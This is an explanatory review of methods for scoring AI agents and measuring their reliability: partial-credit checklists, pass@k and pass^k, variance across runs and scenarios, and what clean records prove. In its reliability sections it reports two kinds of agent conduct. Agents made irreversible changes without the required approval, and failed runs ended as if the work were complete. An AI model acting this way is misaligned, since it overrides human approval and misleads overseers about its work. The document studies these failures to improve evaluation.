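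A failed check also doesn't show why the agent failed. An agent with a low score on tasks with changing instructions, for example, may have failed before the instructions changed. To find out which difficulties, such as conflicting sources or changing instructions, defeated the agents, OSWorld 2.0 examined the runs and recorded whether the agent had handled the difficulty, failed because of it or never faced it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* likewise had to classify the failed runs to find that poor planning and missing verification were more common causes than errors in carrying out individual actions.

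#### Showing early improvement

Partial scores might also reveal improvement before completion rates do. If a change raises an agent from 5 to 15 passed checks out of 27, the completion rate stays the same, but the developer learns that the change helps. In the documentation experiment on Agent-Diff, however, the improvement was clear in the completion rate and uncertain in the partial score. The extra credit Opus 4.7 earned between 300 and 500 steps could be an early sign of tasks it would finish with more steps, or it could come from easy parts of tasks it would never finish.

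Qin and colleagues compared agents with and without a "skill", a set of written instructions for a type of task, to look for improvement that the completion rate misses. They matched 1,946 pairs of runs on the same task with the same model and software. In 879 pairs, both runs failed. The partial score was more than 0.10 higher with the skill in 20.9% of these pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%.

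Qin and colleagues conclude that there are substantial gains and losses that the completion rate doesn't show. But the gains and losses nearly cancel out, as one would also expect if the skills did nothing and agents simply got further on some attempts than on others. The threshold of 0.10 is well above the noise level of 0.037 that they set in advance. Comparing pairs of runs without the skill would show how much of the variation remains when nothing has changed.

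### Agreement with human judgement

Qin and colleagues also compared their partial scores with people's assessments. Their method, which they call Grounded Checklist Partial Credit, has four steps:

1. A language model writes a checklist for each task from the instruction and the benchmark's official tests, without seeing any run.
2. A program rejects any item that does not quote the instruction or that refers to a test that doesn't exist.
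3. A second model reads the log of a run and marks each item as met, not met or impossible to decide from the log.
4. The score is the number of items met divided by the number that the model could decide.

The 87 tasks have a median of eight checklist items. For the comparison, five people assessed 96 runs from 12 tasks without seeing the checklists or the official results. They rated each run's progress and compared runs of the same task. Other methods scored the logs of these runs, including a "holistic" judge, a language model that gives one mark to the whole run.

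| Scoring method | Agreement with people's preferences | Correlation with their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded checklist | 73.0% | 0.38 |
| Grounded checklist plus official result | 65.6% | 0.38 |
| Holistic judge | 61.3% | 0.22 |
| Same five questions for every task | 56.9% | 0.13 |

Random guessing would match people's preferences about half the time, so 73% agreement is better than chance but moderate. The interval for the correlation is also wide, from 0.11 to 0.63. The result supports using task-specific checks rather than one overall impression, at least for ranking runs.

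In the second row, adding the official result lowered the agreement with people's preferences, even though that result is the best evidence of whether the agent finished. This is probably because people could see only the log. Their average score was 8.86 out of 10 for runs that had officially passed and 7.88 for runs that had failed, so they often could not tell that a run had failed. They also didn't agree closely with one another about progress (0.466, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

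Human judgement based on logs is a weak standard for a score that depends on the final state. In one of the study's runs, the log supported all nine items on the checklist, but the official test rejected the file the agent saved. A person reading the log would probably have given that run a high mark too.

The checklist scores had the same weakness. Across the benchmark, a passing run scored higher than a failing one in 68.9% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The method did worse on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, where the passing and failing runs had identical scores in 58 of 74 pairs. For one repair, both runs met all three items the model had derived from the problem description, and only the official tests told them apart. Final-state checks avoid this problem when they test the right things, so the study gives only indirect evidence about how well scores on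 OSWorld 2.0 or Agent-Diff would match expert opinion.

#### Progress and remaining work

For someone who has to finish what an agent started, the time the remaining work will take matters more than how much progress the agent seems to have made. Qin and colleagues did not measure this time, and OSWorld 2.0 estimates only how long a person needs for each whole task, not how long they would need to finish it after a given run.

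The share of failed checks may not predict that time well. Of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents, defined as an average partial score above 0.7 across five models. In a hotel-booking task, a moving pop-up window gets in the way. A person closes it easily, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the window used to be. An agent that never gets past the window may fail most of the checks even though the remaining work is easy for a person.

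In one engineering task, agents had to rebuild a support bracket from a drawing. They produced plausible models with incorrect geometry, so a person might have to measure every part to find the errors, or start again.

A direct test would be to time people completing a sample of unfinished runs and compare that with how long they take to do the whole task themselves. Taking over could sometimes be slower than starting afresh. In the password example, anyone who takes over from Run B must first work out why the shop is down.

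## What scores across many scenarios and repeated runs say about reliability

An agent may complete a scenario in one run and fail it in the next. A partial score describes a single run, so anyone who wants to leave an agent in charge of a live system also needs to know how much its results vary.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Aircraft and nuclear plants must behave consistently, cope with stress and limit harm when something fails, however good their average performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standards to AI agents and divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all. Final states provide only part of the evidence for these measures.

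| Dimension | Question | What final states can show | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Whether the outcome repeats | A log of the steps, time and cost of each run |
| Robustness | Does it cope with failing tools, new data formats and reworded requests? | How far the completion rate drops | Extra runs under those conditions |
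| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Whether each run succeeded | The agent's stated confidence |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Damage still present at the end | A log of violations that leave no trace, such as a skipped identity check |

Their measure of consistent outcomes starts from the share of successful runs on each scenario. If the agent succeeds in a fraction $\hat p_j$ of its runs on scenario $j$, and there are $N$ scenarios, then

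$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (2\hat p_j - 1)^2.$$

An agent scores 1 if every scenario always ends the same way, and 0 if it succeeds in exactly half of its runs on each scenario. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the completion rate. Scores also tend to be slightly too high when there are few runs. With five runs per scenario, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run averages 0.2 instead of 0.

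Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the success rate under changed conditions by the normal success rate and capping the result at 1. An agent that completes 80% of scenarios normally and 60% with reworded instructions scores 0.75. They leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide catastrophic damage by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

Researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task from GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and work with files, and from τ-bench's airline scenarios. Reliability improved much less than accuracy over that period, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Results varied even at a temperature of zero, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The airline part has only 26 tasks, because the other 24 contain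 known errors, so the trend may look different on other work.

### Three agents with the same average

Three agents can have the same average partial score of 0.75 but fail in different ways. The first always passes three of the four checks in every scenario. The second passes all four checks in 75% of its runs on every scenario, and none in the other runs. The third passes all four every time on three-quarters of the scenarios, and none on the rest.

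Two measures separate them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If each run on a scenario succeeds with probability $\theta$, independently of the others, they are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-\theta)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \theta^k.$$

| Agent | Partial score | Completion rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes three of four checks | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
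| Passes all four in 75% of runs | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.996 | 0.32 |
| Passes all four on 75% of scenarios | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Which agent is most useful depends on how its failures can be handled. If the first agent's only failure is leaving the ticket open, a two-line script can close it, and the two together would succeed every time. The second agent suits someone who can test the result and start again from a clean copy. The third is the best to leave unattended, as long as its owner knows which scenarios it can handle.

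### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Nobody knows $\theta$, so evaluators estimate it from repeated runs. If a scenario has $n$ runs and $c$ of them succeed, unbiased estimates come from counting all the groups of $k$ runs that one could pick from the $n$:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

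The fraction in the first formula is the share of groups that contain only failures, and the second formula gives the share that contain only successes. The benchmark's figure is the average of the formula's results over all its scenarios. Both formulas need at least $k$ runs per scenario.

Jha and colleagues ran each ITBench SRE scenario ten times with GPT-4o, and the number of correct diagnoses varied widely between scenarios.

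| Scenario | Correct diagnoses | pass@4 | pass^4 | Observed rate to the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 of 10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 13 | 6 of 10 | 0.995 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 21 | 8 of 10 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The shortcut in the last column gives values that are too high on average, because raising the observed rate to a power keeps its chance errors from canceling out.

Repairs also varied between runs, with the agent repairing scenario 21 in five of its ten runs and scenario 8 in two. Jha and colleagues had tuned the model's settings for consistency, and they attribute the remaining variation to small changes in the live system's measurements, which alter what the model writes next. Some variation on a live system would therefore remain even if the model always gave the same answer to the same input.

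### Thinkingbox: 507 tasks, 20 runs each

The largest set of repeated runs comes from ThinkingBox, a benchmark of business tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking and consulting. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller, played by a language model, who wants a quiet hotel room. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, add the preference to the booking and close the support ticket.

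Microsoft first published results for 12 models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, now cover 18, each with 20 runs on all 507 tasks. These are four of them:

| Model | Completion rate | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in some runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
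| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 complete almost the same share of runs, but Astra is dependable on more than three times as many tasks. Kimi succeeds at least once on nearly every task. Astra resembles the third agent in the invented example, and Kimi resembles the second. A company could learn what Astra can do by trying each task a few times, but the same test would reveal much less about Kimi.

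The overall completion rate is a poor basis for estimating pass^k, as GPT-5.4's results show. GPT-5.4 passed all 20 runs on 25% of tasks, but with its completion rate of 65.4%, it would have done so on only about 0.02% if every task were equally hard.

The published pass^20 figures should be compared with care. Li and colleagues generally raise each task's success rate to the twentieth power, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes and so cannot separate weak models. This gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 30.6% rather than 25.2%. The figure for Claude Opus 5, however, equals the share of tasks it passed in all 20 runs. The counts in the table are not affected by this difference.

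Some of the variation comes from the test setup rather than the agents. The simulated user's wording changes from run to run, and its replies sometimes include made-up information. Two language models flagged 6.3% of its follow-up messages as unsupported by the facts it had, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they checked. Runs that hit technical errors also count as failures.

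#### Retries on a live system

An agent with a high pass@20 may succeed if it is run repeatedly, but someone has to recognise the successful attempt. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent made at least one change to the records and ended the conversation as if the work were done. In 67% of them, the agent did both and its last tool call returned no explicit error. A supervisor who checked only for these signs would accept most of the failed runs.

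Each attempt in the benchmark starts from a clean copy of the system, but on a live system a second attempt starts from the state the first one left. In 43% of the failed runs, the final state contained a record or side effect that the task did not call for. Pass@k therefore overstates what retries can achieve unless the owner can restore the system between attempts.

### Consistency against breadth

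*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark has 100 programming tasks in code repositories, with partial credit and five runs per task. Opus averaged 67.3% and Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Opus earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, and Astra did so on 36. But Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Opus on nine. A team that can test several attempts and keep the best would do better with Opus, and a team that will use the first attempt would do better with Astra.

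Partial scores also show how much unfinished runs vary. If an agent's partial score is 0.9 in one run and 0.2 in the next, pass-or-fail grading counts both as failures, so the agent looks consistent. The standard deviation of a model's scores on the same task averaged 7.3 points for Astra and 13.6 for Opus.

The results slightly overstate how well Opus would do in real use. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated any run that reached the limit on steps or output, though a user would regard such a run as a failure. They discarded 27 Opus runs for this reason, compared with the 500 that counted, and none of Astra's.

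### Damage that a single test misses

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tests whether an agent that causes damage on a task does so on every run. If it did, safety tests would need only one run per task to find the dangerous agents. The paper uses AgentRelBench, which has 20 tasks in customer service and IT support. The benchmark's grader searches the state diff for irreversible changes outside the task's scope.

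In one task, the agent should wait for a board's approval before making an irreversible change. Llama 3.3 70B went ahead without it in 12 of 16 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 5 of 32. Across 2,128 runs by nine models, no model caused damage on every run of any task.

Khurdi then calculates how often a single run would have missed the danger. If model and task pair $i$ caused damage in $d_i$ of its $n_i$ runs, and there are $P$ pairs with at least one damaging run, the miss rate is

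$$M = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

For the 13 such pairs in the development pool, $M$ is 0.80, so a single test of a damage-prone pair would have shown no damage four times in five. The true miss rate may be higher. A pair was counted only if at least one of its eight runs did damage, so no pair could have a miss rate above 7/8, and pairs that cause damage once in a hundred runs would usually be left out.

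The models held out for confirmation produced five damage-prone pairs, fewer than the minimum of eight that Khurdi set before the experiment. Their miss rate was 0.575, or 0.494 if pairs with more damaging runs get more weight. Khurdi reports this result as underpowered rather than confirmation.

For Claude Opus 4.6 on the approval task, one run misses the danger 84% of the time. The chance of seeing no damage falls below 5% only after 18 runs, because

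$$\left(\tfrac{27}{32}\right)^{18} \approx 0.047.$$

Some dangerous tasks may still cause damage on every run. Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be neither rare nor certain, which makes intermediate rates more likely than in ordinary work. Five held-out pairs are also too few to rule this out. Even if up to 45% of damage-prone pairs caused damage every time, a sample of five could contain none of them. Ordinary failures can repeat on every run, as when GPT-6 Astra failed 147 Thinkingbox tasks in all 20 runs.

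### Variation between runs and between scenarios

An agent's results vary because it does better on some scenarios than on others, and because it does not always do equally well on the same one. Let $\theta_j$ be its chance of success on scenario $j$ and $\mu$ the average of these chances. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result on a randomly chosen scenario then splits into two parts:

$$\mu(1-\mu) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\theta_j)}_{\tau^2,\ \text{between scenarios}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{E}[\theta_j(1-\theta_j)]}_{\sigma^2,\ \text{between runs}}.$$

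The published standard errors for Thinkingbox imply that differences between scenarios account for about 85% of the variance for GPT-6 Astra, but a little under half for Kimi-K3. This difference explains the gap in their dependability. If an agent succeeds on scenario $j$ with probability $\theta_j$, and these probabilities have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$ across scenarios, then its average chance of succeeding twice in a row on the same scenario is $\mu^2 + \tau^2$. Of two agents with the same completion rate, the one whose failures are concentrated in particular scenarios is therefore more likely to repeat a success.

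The split also determines what extra runs are good for. With $n$ runs on each of $N$ scenarios, the variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}{N}.$$

More runs reduce only the second term, while more scenarios reduce both, so an evaluator who wants a more precise completion rate should usually add scenarios. By this formula, running each task 20 times instead of once cut the standard error of Kimi's completion rate from about 2.2 percentage points to 1.6, and of Astra's from 2.2 to 2.0. The repeated runs were still necessary, because one run per task cannot show which successes repeat.

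*ExpertCrowd-SWE* reports intervals that allow for the choice of tasks and intervals that allow only for variation between runs. The first kind range from ±3.3 to ±5.5 points and are two to ten times as wide as the second. Claude Fable 5.1 had the narrowest interval between runs, at ±0.4 points, even though its scores on individual tasks varied more than any other model's, because good and bad luck on different tasks cancelled out in the average. A stable benchmark score is therefore no evidence that an agent will do equally well each time it repeats the same task.

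### Intervals by scenario

To allow for the choice of scenarios, an evaluator first averages the runs of each scenario to get $\bar{x}_j$, and then treats each scenario as one observation:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\bar{x}_j - \bar{x})^2}.$$

With a reasonable number of scenarios, the 95% interval is roughly $\bar{x} \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$. The alternative is a bootstrap, which draws $N$ scenarios at random from the benchmark with replacement, keeps all the runs of each, and calculates the average score. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range of the middle 95% of the averages.

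To compare two agents on the same scenarios, the evaluator should compute the interval from the difference between their scores on each scenario, because hard scenarios tend to lower both scores. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Opus 5.5 leads Astra by 3.6 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 9.7.

Treating every run as independent can make the confidence interval far too narrow. Fu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra 15 times on each of 20 Incident-Arena tasks, and it passed 59% of the 300 runs. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of about 53% to 65%. Their bootstrap over tasks gives 43% to 74%.

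The wider interval is right for someone who wants to know how Astra would do on other incidents of this kind. It would be too wide for a company whose agent will face only these 20, because the choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty.

#### Variants of one template

Benchmark authors often make several scenarios from one template by changing a name, a number or the tools available. An agent that does not understand the underlying fault will probably fail every variant, so the second failure says little that the first did not. If results within a group of $m$ scenarios have correlation $\rho$, the group is worth only

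$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent scenarios. Ten variants with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2.

In Incident-Arena, three tasks inject the same two faults into an imitation of Slack, and Astra passed two of its 45 runs on them. Another two tasks share a single fault, and Astra passed all 30 runs. These five tasks count as closer to two pieces of evidence than to five about how well Astra handles faults in general.

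ITBench has 42 SRE scenarios, 21 with traces (records of how requests travel between services) and 21 without. GPT-4o's diagnosis rate of 13.8% has a published standard error of 1.7 points, almost exactly what 420 independent runs would give. If the ten runs of each scenario instead had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 3.9 points. It would be about 5.4 points if the versions with and without traces were also as alike as repeated runs of one scenario.

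The remedy is to average the scores for each template's variants first, then calculate the confidence interval over those averages. This requires a fair number of templates, because a bootstrap over five or six gives little information about templates outside the benchmark.

### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails with probability $f$, it gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-f)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

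$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works well once $n$ is above 20 or so.

| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An agent that fails one time in ten would still complete twenty runs in a row without failing 12% of the time. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no failures. If one run fails, the number needed rises to about 4,700.

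Twenty clean runs of one scenario support the 14% limit on the failure rate for that scenario alone. If an evaluator instead picks 20 scenarios at random from an agent's future work and runs each one once, a clean record supports the same limit for that work as a whole. Running each of the 20 scenarios a thousand times would not lower the limit, because the agent could still always fail up to 14% of the remaining scenarios.

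The formula also does not apply to records selected for having no failures. GPT-6 Astra's 231 perfect tasks on Thinkingbox add up to 4,620 runs without a failure, but this does not establish a failure rate below 0.1%, because some of those tasks probably just had a lucky set of runs.

### Distance from the last nine

Engineers often express reliability in nines, so a service that works 99.9% of the time has three. The full title of the Incident-Arena paper speaks of getting agents to "the last nine of reliability", which is an aim rather than a result. These are the figures for its three strongest models:

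| Model | Completion rate | pass^3 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 41% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 24% | 18% |

The figures combine five levels of reasoning effort. The last two columns are probably a little too high because they use powers of the observed rates.

Many of the failures came after the agent had found the right repair. Across all ten models, agents carried out every action of the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of the runs that failed, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog of messages was still clearing. Nearly all the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent went on to change a setting it had already corrected.

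Longer reasoning helped little, if at all. For the eight models with five effort levels, the completion rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, a gain that could be due to chance. The average cost of a run more than doubled. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents would gain more from testing the repair under load and then leaving it alone than from longer reasoning.

Showing that an agent is 99.9% reliable would also be expensive. A single agent would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, as many as the whole experiment had across ten models and 20 tasks. At Astra's average of $3.28 per run, model usage alone would cost nearly $10,000. Astra never failed on three of the tasks, but with only 15 runs on each, its true failure rate on any one of them could still be as high as 18%. A more realistic target is 90% reliability, which would take 29 runs without a failure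 to show.
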